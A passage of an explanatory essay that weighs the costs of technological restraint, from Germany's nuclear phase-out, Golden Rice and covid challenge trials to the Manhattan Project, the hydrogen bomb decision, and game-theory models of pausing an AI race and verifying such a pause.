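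Nuclear power may also do more harm than Kharecha and Hansen assumed. *Proximity to nuclear power plants associated with increased cancer mortality* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2026) reports that American counties closer to working nuclear plants have higher cancer death rates, though the researchers emphasise that they have not established a cause. Even if nuclear power had killed a hundred times as many people as Kharecha and Hansen calculated, it would still have prevented a net total of about 1.35 million deaths on their other assumptions.

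The 1.84 million prevented deaths are a benefit of reactors that people built. To estimate the benefits lost through restraint, we need to look at reactors that governments closed early or that nobody built.

### Reactors that Germany closed

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors, and it closed the last in 2023. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because more people died from air pollution.

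*Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) describes how researchers trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and transmission limits. They then ran the model twice, once with the nuclear reactors closed and once with them still working. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity, even after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables.

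This method is better than assuming a substitute. It also answers the objection that wind and solar power replaced the reactors. If Germany would have built the same wind farms anyway and had kept the reactors running, the wind farms would have replaced coal.

Other estimates are higher. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported on an earlier version of the same study, which put the cost at $12.2 billion a year. The published cost is lower, so 1,100 deaths a year may also be too high. The campaign group WePlanet, in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated 19,200 premature deaths from the loss of 800 TWh between 2011 and 2023. That is 24 deaths per TWh, close to the European figure for coal, because WePlanet assumed that coal replaced 98% of the nuclear electricity.

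The cost also depends on what Germany would otherwise have done. It had legislated a gradual phase-out in 2002 and did not extend the reactors' lives until 2010. The 2011 decision cost less when measured against the 2002 plan than against the 2010 extension, because some of the reactors would have closed anyway under the 2002 plan.

We have to weigh these costs against the accidents that the closures may have prevented. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. By one estimate, an older American reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage each year. If the true chance for German reactors were ten times higher, closing eight of them would prevent 0.004 accidents a year. To justify a cost of €3 billion a year, each accident would have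 to cost €750 billion. This calculation leaves out the reduction in nuclear waste from closing reactors.

### Reactors that nobody built

The harm from not building reactors is much harder to estimate. In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimated that the slowdown in reactor building after the 1986 Chernobyl accident caused the loss of 318 million years of life.

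They compared the 34 countries that have ever had a reactor before and after the accident. Each country's yearly growth in operating reactors fell by about 0.3 reactors on average. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that comes to 389 missing plants. They then used satellite data from 2001 to 2020 to estimate how much the air cleared in the nearest city when a nuclear plant started up. They converted this improvement into about 816,000 years of life gained per plant, then multiplied by 389 to get the total.

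The total is not reliable. The 389 seems to be a number of reactors, while the 816,000 years are for a whole plant, which often has several reactors. If plants have two reactors on average, the total is half as large. But other versions of the comparison, which allow for income or for each country's trend, give a drop of 0.6 to 0.7 reactors a year, which would roughly double the total. Makarin and colleagues say that readers should not take the estimate literally, and that they could not calculate the value of the accidents avoided.

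A more basic objection is that construction might have slowed even without Chernobyl. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, so many of the reactors that started up in the 1980s were the last from an earlier boom. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) argues that the accident was only one of the industry's difficulties. Cost was another. Since the 1980s, companies have stopped work on 90 reactors worldwide, including 40 in the United States. The estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction, and in 2017 two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a similar pair after spending billions.

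Opposition may be part of the reason reactors were expensive. If they would have been too expensive even without it, nobody needed to refrain from building them. Makarin and colleagues describe regulators who changed the requirements while plants were under construction, causing expensive delays. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. If those states were just expensive places to build, coal plants should have cost more there too.

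Korzekwa, of AI Impacts, thinks safety oversight made American reactors ten times more expensive to build. Regulation directly costs an average plant only about $60 million a year, so a tenfold increase would have to come mostly from delays and redesign. He also points out that reactors were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970. Companies then built fewer reactors because of opposition, so they learned less from building them. Some of today's high cost may therefore be a delayed effect of earlier restraint.

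A fair estimate would leave out reactors that would have been too expensive even under stable rules. Nobody has a good estimate of how many there were, so any global total is very uncertain.

Restraint can also make existing technology more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, the average age of reactors rose by nearly four years more in democracies than in other countries. Utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and older reactors have more accidents. Building fewer new reactors for the sake of safety may therefore have increased the risk from old ones.

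### Weeks saved in vaccine trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers have to wait for participants to catch the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people for their covid vaccine trial in 2020 and waited for 170 cases. In a *human challenge trial*, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, so they can test a vaccine on far fewer people in less time. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

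Korzekwa thinks challenge trials might have made vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. In its list of technologies not pursued, AI Impacts gives a much higher figure of 100,000 to a million lives, along with $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

The number of doses could explain a difference of this size, because early approval saves far fewer lives if the factories are not ready. Suppose each person at high risk had a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying of covid in the month gained, and the vaccine would have prevented 90% of those deaths. If manufacturers had enough doses for 20 million such people, approval a month earlier would have saved 9,000 lives. With enough for 200 million, it would have saved 90,000.

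Even the gain of a month is uncertain. Researchers would first have needed to find a dose of virus that infected volunteers without making them dangerously ill. The volunteers would mostly have been young and healthy, so the results might not have applied to the old people who most needed protection. Regulators would probably still have wanted a large trial to look for rare side effects. The time gained would have depended on how long each complete plan took, not just on the lengths of the small and large trials.

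Korzekwa also suspects that scientists are worse at challenge trials because they have run so few. He found at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, compared with about 6,000 trials of treatments and other interventions for covid alone. If he is right, the old norm against challenge trials made them less useful in 2020.

### Golden Rice

In 2000, a team led by Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced Golden Rice, which was engineered to produce beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries. The Philippines did not approve commercial growing until 2021, and a court revoked that approval in 2024.

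Supporters of genetically modified crops blame regulation and protest for the delay in growing golden rice. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over the previous decade. But they treated the rice as available since the early 2000s. The version announced in 2000 contained little beta-carotene, and researchers first reported one with about twenty times as much in 2005. Breeders then had to transfer the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow, and an early line yielded less than ordinary rice in Philippine field trials. If farmers could not have had a good variety before 2015, regulators did not cause the losses in the preceding decade.

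Strict rules and protests may have caused some of the delay that looks technical. Breeders needed permits for field trials, and without those trials they could not find out that a line yielded poorly. In 2013 protesters destroyed one of the Philippine trial fields. We therefore can't subtract the technical delay and attribute only the rest to regulation.

One could compare Golden Rice with a crop that breeders enriched by ordinary methods, such as orange-fleshed sweet potato, which faced no special rules. If the sweet potato reached farmers much faster, regulation would be a more likely explanation for Golden Rice's delay, though the two crops differ in other ways. Estimates of the benefits lost to the delay should also allow for vitamin A capsules, which already protect many of the same children.

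### Who gets the blame

People blame regulators more for harms than for lost benefits, partly because the people a refused product would have saved don't know it. Korzekwa thinks this helps explain how regulators can keep refusing technologies worth billions of dollars. He isn't sure whether anyone designed the system this way or it is a side effect of politics, where people gain more from assigning blame than from giving credit.

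An invented example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose a product has a chance q of doing 500 units of harm, and otherwise does 100 units of good. The public gains on average from approval if

(1 − q) × 100 > q × 500

which is true when q is below about 17%. Now suppose the regulator gets all the blame for the harm but only a tenth of the credit for the good. The 100 becomes 10, and approval is in the regulator's interest only when q is below about 2%. A regulator who follows that interest will refuse every product with a risk between 2% and 17%, although the public would be better off with them.

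Voters can make the same mistake without any regulator. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people remember Chernobyl, while nobody can easily trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. But he says the benefits of the phase-out are hard to measure, so its supporters may be partly right.

A company that sells a product receives much of the benefit but often does not pay for all the harm, so it has a reason to take too much risk. A cautious regulator may partly correct for that, so regulators' bias toward caution does not prove that regulation is too strict overall. For any new technology, it matters whether the company or the regulator makes the final decision.

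### What a pause in AI development would cost

Many proposals to pause AI would stop companies from training more capable models but leave existing ones in use. People could still use these models to write software, translate documents and analyse medical data, and businesses could still find new uses for them. Under such a pause, people would therefore lose only the additional benefits that more capable models would have brought.

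In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), expected AI to raise American output by only about 1% over the same period. Both estimates predate the models of 2025 and 2026, and both were mainly about businesses adopting the kind of AI that already existed, so a pause on training would leave most of those gains in place.

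Forecasts of larger benefits depend on future models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. If AI raised growth from 3% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave the economy about 6% smaller throughout the boom than it would otherwise have been. But no economy at the technological frontier has ever grown at 10% a year for long, so history is little help in judging how likely such growth is. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would profit from such a boom.

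His medical forecast is also speculative, since treatments have to be tested after they are invented. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing took most of the year. Better AI might not shorten trials much, although it could help researchers choose treatments less likely to fail in them.

Even a speculative benefit has some value, so someone who counts a small chance of catastrophe should also count a small chance of cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A pause could cause similar deaths by delaying cures, though nobody could identify the victims in advance.

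About 60 million people die each year. Suppose future AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, or 6 million a year. If pausing training for a year delayed that benefit by a year, 6 million people would die who could have been saved. But suppose there is only a one in five chance that AI will do this much good, and that the pause would delay cures by only six months, because trials and factories take time anyway and researchers can keep working with existing models. The expected loss then falls to 600,000 lives. These assumptions are invented, but people who disagree about how much we would lose by pausing could use the same steps to find out where they differ.

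With about 8 billion people alive, the two figures make B/L about 0.075% and 0.0075%. If we count each present life equally and ignore economic gains, the year's pause would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by at least that much to be worth it. The required reduction would be larger if AI could also greatly lengthen healthy lives, as Bostrom's model allows, and smaller if future generations count.

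Amodei expects huge benefits from AI but still wants to slow its development. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use the time to make AI safer. His proposal would also sacrifice fewer benefits than a full pause, because companies would keep training models, but more slowly. He also warns that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian governments. That risk belongs in S, the harm from refraining while others proceed, and adding it to B too would count it twice.

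## Judging whether others would build it anyway

People often argue for racing to build a technology on the grounds that if they don't build it, their rivals will. In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a philosophy teacher describes this argument as the standard answer to students who ask why companies are still building AI that might kill everyone.

The argument that others would build it anyway has four unstated premises: rivals are trying to build the technology, they are close to succeeding, they would carry on if we stopped, and they would do worse things with it than we would. If the premises are independent, someone who is 80% sure of each should be only about 41% sure of all four. They are not quite independent, because a rival who is trying hard is also more likely to be close.

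In the formula, these premises help determine r, the chance that restraint holds, and S, what we lose by refraining while others proceed. If rivals aren't trying, or would stop when we did, r is high. If they are trying but are years behind, we could stop for a while and still have time to restart, so S is small. S is also small if the technology is equally dangerous whoever builds it.

### Fission research, 1939 to 1945

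In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. If each split also released neutrons that split more nuclei, a chain reaction might power a bomb. On 2 February 1939, Leo Szilard, then in New York, wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie suggesting that physicists not publish such results, so that Germany would not learn of them.

Joliot's team found the neutrons and published in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found them too, but held back their papers. In April Joliot turned down another appeal to withhold results, partly because the American press had already reported similar work. On 22 April his team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split, enough to sustain a chain reaction. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities about the possible uses of fission, and officials in Berlin called a meeting for 29 April.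 Szilard's plan needed every capable laboratory to agree, so Joliot's refusal defeated it.

A later embargo worked better. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee that persuaded authors to withhold papers on fission. By then there was a war on, and most of the physicists concerned were on the same side. The secrecy may have hurt the German programme. Fermi's unpublished measurements showed that pure graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many, while a German measurement in 1941 suggested that it couldn't. The Germans relied on scarce heavy water instead, though some historians think they did so mainly because pure graphite was expensive. But the secrecy also tipped off the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

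The American project began as a race against Germany. The table compares what the Allies knew with what historians have since learned.

| Date | Evidence the Allies had | What Germany was doing |
|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines | The army was starting to organise fission research |
| Summer 1941 | A British committee thought a bomb feasible, but had little information about German progress | Small teams were experimenting with reactors |
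| June 1942 | Rumours and a few reports from scientists | The armaments minister, Albert Speer, was funding modest reactor research and no large bomb project |
| Early 1944 | British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large-scale programme | Reactor experiments continued |
| November 1944 | An American mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg, which showed that a bomb was not close | Nobody had built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction |

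In 1941 it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. Germany had excellent physicists, uranium and at least a year of work behind it, and it would have been a disaster if Hitler had the only atomic bomb. S was therefore very large, and even a modest chance that the Germans were close justified a major effort. But the evidence showed only that they were interested and capable. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, checked German lecture lists during the war and found most of his former colleagues still teaching at their usual universities, which suggested that nobody had gathered them for a huge secret project.

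Germany chose a small programme in the same month that Roosevelt approved full-scale construction. For more than two years afterwards, the Americans raced a rival that had effectively dropped out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, did not accept the British conclusion in early 1944, because he thought a lack of evidence might only mean that the Germans were good at keeping secrets. The Strasbourg papers were much harder to explain as a result of German secrecy.

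The Manhattan Project continued after its original reason, the fear of a German bomb, had gone. Its leaders already had other uses for the weapon in mind. In May 1943 a committee overseeing the project had discussed dropping it on the Japanese fleet. The government had also spent most of the project's eventual cost of about $2 billion, and officials expected the bomb to help them deal with the Soviet Union. By 1944 scientists had less influence than an opinion piece on the site Common Dreams suggests. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of that year after hearing that Germany had no bomb project, and he seems to have been the only scientist who left for that reason. He later wrote that colleagues had stayed out of scientific curiosity, to shorten the war with Japan, or for fear of harming their careers.

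Nobody had decided in 1942 what evidence about Germany would end the Manhattan Project, or who would review that evidence. A government that starts building a technology because of a rival could decide both at the start. A review might still have approved building the bomb for use against Japan, but officials would have had to defend that reason separately.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

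The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years before the date American intelligence had considered most likely. Some American scientists and officials wanted the United States to respond with a crash programme to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that might be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether it should.

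The committee met at the end of October. All eight members present opposed the crash programme, although they thought it had a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex saying that the United States should never build the weapon. They answered the race argument by saying that an American Super would not deter the Soviets from making one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

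Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate minority annex. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but made restraint conditional. They proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought other countries would probably be able to detect a test even without inspectors. The pledge would therefore have been easier to check than the Baruch Plan of 1946, which had required international control of atomic energy.

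On 31 January 1950, President Truman met three advisers for a few minutes. By most accounts he asked whether the Soviets could build the hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. He also needed to know whether they would build it if the United States held back, and how much harm a Soviet lead would do. These questions mattered at least as much as whether the Soviets could build it.

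| Date | Country | Device | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first two-stage hydrogen device, too bulky to be a practical weapon | 10.4 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A single-stage bomb that got part of its energy from fusion | 0.4 megatons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Castle Bravo, a two-stage device using solid fuel | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | A two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 megatons |

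### York's alternative worlds

Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In *The Advisors* (1976), he compared the actual world with two alternatives.

In the scenario he thought most likely, the United States improves its atomic bombs but does not develop the Super. The Soviets test their partly fusion-powered bomb in August 1953 anyway, and the Americans then start a programme of their own. Without the Mike test to warn them, or its fallout to analyse, the Soviets take longer to develop a two-stage bomb, so the United States still builds one first or at about the same time.

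In the worst plausible alternative, the Soviets test a two-stage bomb in November 1955, as they actually did, despite American restraint. York thought the Soviet lead would have been short, and a rough calculation supports him. The Americans took 33 months from Truman's decision to Mike. If they had started in August 1953 and taken just as long, they would have tested in May 1956, six months after the Soviets. By then they would also have had well over 1,000 atomic bombs, some with yields of up to 500 kilotons, against a few hundred Soviet ones at most. York concluded that waiting would not have seriously endangered the United States.

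Soviet records and memoirs, mostly published after 1990, weaken the first alternative. Soviet physicists had been studying hydrogen bombs since the mid-1940s, and Andrei Sakharov had worked out the idea behind the 1953 bomb by the end of 1948. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Veterans of the Soviet programme also say they got no useful information from Mike's fallout because they were not equipped to collect it properly. But the Soviet government formally ordered the bomb's construction on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, so his decision may have sped up a programme already under way.

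This evidence barely weakens York's worst case, which already assumes that the Soviets would not have slowed down. A better objection is that York knew when the Soviet tests had happened, which a president deciding in January 1950 could not. The Soviets had just tested an atomic bomb four years earlier than the Americans expected, so a cautious president might have feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1952. Even a short Soviet monopoly might have frightened America's allies or encouraged Stalin to take risks.

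York's comparison is still useful because it separates r, the chance that the Soviets would have refrained, from S, the harm to the United States from waiting if they did not. r was probably low, but S was also small. Suppose r was 10%. By the earlier formula, restraint was worth trying if G, the value of successful restraint, was more than nine times S. The value of a world without hydrogen bombs might well have been more than nine times the harm from a six-month Soviet lead in a weapon the United States could answer with atomic bombs. But if waiting would have given the Soviets a lead of several years, S would have been much larger.

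### When two racing states would both stop

Game theorists model this kind of problem as a game in which each player's payoff depends on both players' choices. An outcome is stable if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, racing is better for each player whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a *trust dilemma*, each player would rather stop if it knew the other would too.

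*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes a simple prisoner's dilemma in which each country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most human mental work.) A country that pauses alone therefore always becomes less secure, but this result follows directly from leaving catastrophe out of the payoff. The paper justifies the omission by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate risk, while losing control of AI is a prospective one.

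*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline programme and a faster, less careful one. If the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of going faster, both are likely to accelerate. If the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though both might still accelerate. The basic model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so it can compare faster and slower races but not a race with a moratorium. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that including risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

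Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would be powerful enough to give a decisive military advantage, they say, racing towards it also risks great-power war and loss of control over the AI. A state that cares most about survival should therefore prefer that both sides stop.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when each description is right. Two states choose whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0. A catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by C. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses has none.

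Suppose the states are equally capable, and the rival pauses. In one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Pausing is then better if

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) < 0.5

which is true when C is above about 1.6. If the rival is racing, C must be above about 8.9 before a state does better by pausing alone. The same formulas give three ranges.

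| Cost of catastrophe, if winning safely is worth 1 | Stable outcomes for equal states |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race, or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

In the middle range, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. If one state has a clear lead, with an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, there is also a range where only the leader pauses. The leader will pause alone once C passes about 1.4, because it can probably win without cutting corners. The laggard needs C above about 3.6, because racing is its best chance of overtaking.

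These thresholds depend heavily on the 15% risk. If racing gave the same advantage but carried only a 1% risk, a mutual pause between two equal states would not be stable until C reached about 38, instead of 1.6. Governments that disagree about the risk may therefore be playing different games. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and two states that pause will still produce a safe superintelligence. The model therefore leaves out the benefits lost through delay and assumes that enough care removes all danger, both of which may make pausing look better than it is.

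Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see C as higher, and cite public letters, polls and international declarations since 2023. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of falling behind. It warns that officials who find that risk unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control.

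### Races between companies

Companies can also race each other inside one country, where a government could impose a common rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their pace of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

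Both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if

yearly risk from racing > (1 − g)(α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is how fast their profits grow when both race. If safety research moves at 40% of top speed and profits would grow by 5% a year, racing is worse for both firms than pacing when the risk from racing, averaged into a constant yearly rate, is above 3%. Only racing is stable at low risk, both strategies are stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a public that counted lost lives would want them to slow down at a lower risk.

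*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much competition might matter, using assumed numbers. In its model, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. Adding more laboratories makes each one race harder. If every laboratory had to publish its findings on capabilities immediately, the opposite of Szilard's plan for secrecy, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. But publication would also help any outsider who hasn't agreed to slow down.

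Two leading developers have said they would prefer to stop together. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and ask what would make such an agreement work. These statements count against the premise that rivals would carry on regardless, though the two men risk little by making them.

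### How verification changes the result

*Racing to Ruin* models a race between two firms in which a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, even though they would stop if each could see clearly what the other was doing. Much faster detection solves this problem, but a moderate improvement can make cooperation harder. A firm that expects to learn soon whether its rival has stopped may keep racing until it finds out, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Both firms also race until disaster if each thinks the other is probably a fanatic who will never stop.

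*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower, each of which can comply or secretly advance. Before paying for inspections, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances and the other never responds, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. Without inspections this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race.

With inspections, a country that catches its rival cheating in time starts racing again, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If q is the chance of being caught, cheating does not pay when

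1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5

or when q is at least 32%. Inspectors therefore need not catch every violation. But they do have to find it before the cheat catches up with the leader, and this becomes harder as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding computers. Once a secret programme starts, it can move faster than it could have at the beginning.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of complying, after paying for inspections |
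|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Both countries would get a payoff of 1.0 from racing, so complying stops being worth the cost of inspections at month 18.9. The agreement can last until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, but it can't begin if they cost twice as much. The agreement lasts until month 25.5 if the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research and inspectors can confirm that it does.

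These dates are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. The dates also depend on the level of risk. In most of the calculations, governments think a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, but in the scenario from which Gan takes the speed of AI progress, the chance is 80%. If governments believe that figure, the leader would rather wait than restart a race it expects to kill everyone, so its threat to restart isn't credible. An agreement then works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4.

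Gan also finds that an agreement between close rivals is harder to keep, because a cheat needs less time to get ahead. Roussel and colleagues find that a less damaging catastrophe is enough to make equals both pause than to make a leader and a laggard both pause, but they leave out secret cheating, which Gan studies. An equal rival may be more willing to sign an agreement but also harder to police, so a small gap between two countries does not by itself make restraint more or less likely.

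### The gap between American and Chinese developers

People who use the race argument about AI usually have China in mind. Roussel and colleagues cite an objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan of more than $53 billion to pursue superintelligence. The developer DeepSeek also says it aims to build AGI. Some Chinese companies are clearly trying to build such systems, but the Chinese government's priorities are less clear. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting people and businesses to use AI.

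China is fairly close to the United States in AI, judging by the models that companies release. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The Stanford AI Index for 2025 reported that the American lead in a popular ranking based on users' preferences had shrunk from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year. But when the American government's AI testing centre evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found them well behind American models on software engineering and cybersecurity. Users comparing short answers may not notice differences that matter on long, difficult tasks.

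Released models are also an imperfect guide to what developers have, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. A country can't respond to progress it doesn't know about, and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that hiding capabilities in this way makes it harder to sustain a slower pace.

If the United States stopped, China could take more than seven months to close a seven-month gap, because it would have less American work to copy. Some of its progress comes from American published research, models that anyone can download, and answers copied from American systems. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect millions of answers from its models for training. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch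 a leader that has stopped. If it had the same computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would need only 4.4 months. The six and 12 months are assumptions from a scenario, and nobody has measured the 81%.

China's computing power is evidence of how much it could do alone. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, and China about 15%. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the American ban on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese developers may therefore be able to follow American developers closely but advance much more slowly without them. If so, an American pause would slow Chinese developers too, though it would not stop them.

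The fourth premise, that China would do worse with the technology, depends on which danger is at issue. If the danger is that a government will use AI to dominate others, it matters a great deal which government gets it first. If the danger is that nobody can control the AI, the builder's caution matters more than its nationality.

### Signs that a race is real

Someone who says a rival is racing should be able to point to signs like those below.

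| Where to look | The race is probably real | The race may be imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | The rival is building large facilities that would make little sense for anything else | Work stays in small laboratories, as in Germany after 1942 |
| People | Leading specialists move to new sites or stop publishing together, as Flyorov noticed in 1942 | They keep their ordinary jobs, as most of Peierls's former colleagues did |
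| Source of progress | The rival sometimes gets ahead, or advances by methods that nobody else has used | It repeats each advance some months after the leader reveals it |
| Response to restraint | It speeds up or stays the same when others verifiably slow down | It matches small steps, or offers terms that others could check |
| Who reports the race | People who would lose money or influence if it were true also believe it | Most of the evidence comes from people who want funding to compete |

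A rival that fails most of these tests may still be hiding its work. Finding no evidence of a programme should reassure us more when we would be more likely to detect a real one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is secretly racing, and that intelligence services would detect such a programme 80% of the time. If the services look and find nothing, that estimate should fall to about 17%. If they would detect a programme just 20% of the time, it should fall only to about 44%. Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the computers inside are training a more capable model or answering customers' questions.

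## Deciding how long to wait and what waiting would teach

Even if rivals would hold back too, somebody has to decide how long to wait. In the formula for V, development resumes after d years whatever anyone has learned. But people may find out during the delay that the technology is harmless, or that nobody should ever build it. The value of a delay depends heavily on how likely they are to learn either of these things.

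The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928, and nobody suspected until 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer. By then refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans around the world contained them, and governments did not agree to cut production until 1987.

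People would probably have learned nothing about ozone from a ten-year pause on CFCs in 1928. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can detect quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a natural area if nobody yet knows how much it is worth preserved. They found that when one choice can't be undone and people will know more later, a planner who compares only average outcomes will make the irreversible choice too often. The comparison leaves out *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

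In this invented example, a technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that does 100 units of harm and an 80% chance of doing 40 units of good. Waiting reduces the good to 30 units.

| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If disastrous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | +40 | −100 | +12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and build only if harmless | +30 | 0 | +24 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and go ahead | +30 | −100 | +4 |

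If q is the chance that waiting reveals the truth, waiting is better when

24q + 4(1 − q) > 12

or when q is above 40%. A delay with only a 10% chance of teaching anyone anything would be worth 6, half as much as going ahead. The possibility of disaster is therefore not enough to justify waiting.

More generally, let p be the chance of disaster, D its cost and c the benefit lost by waiting. As long as people would go ahead if they learned nothing, waiting is better when

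q > (1 − p)c / pD

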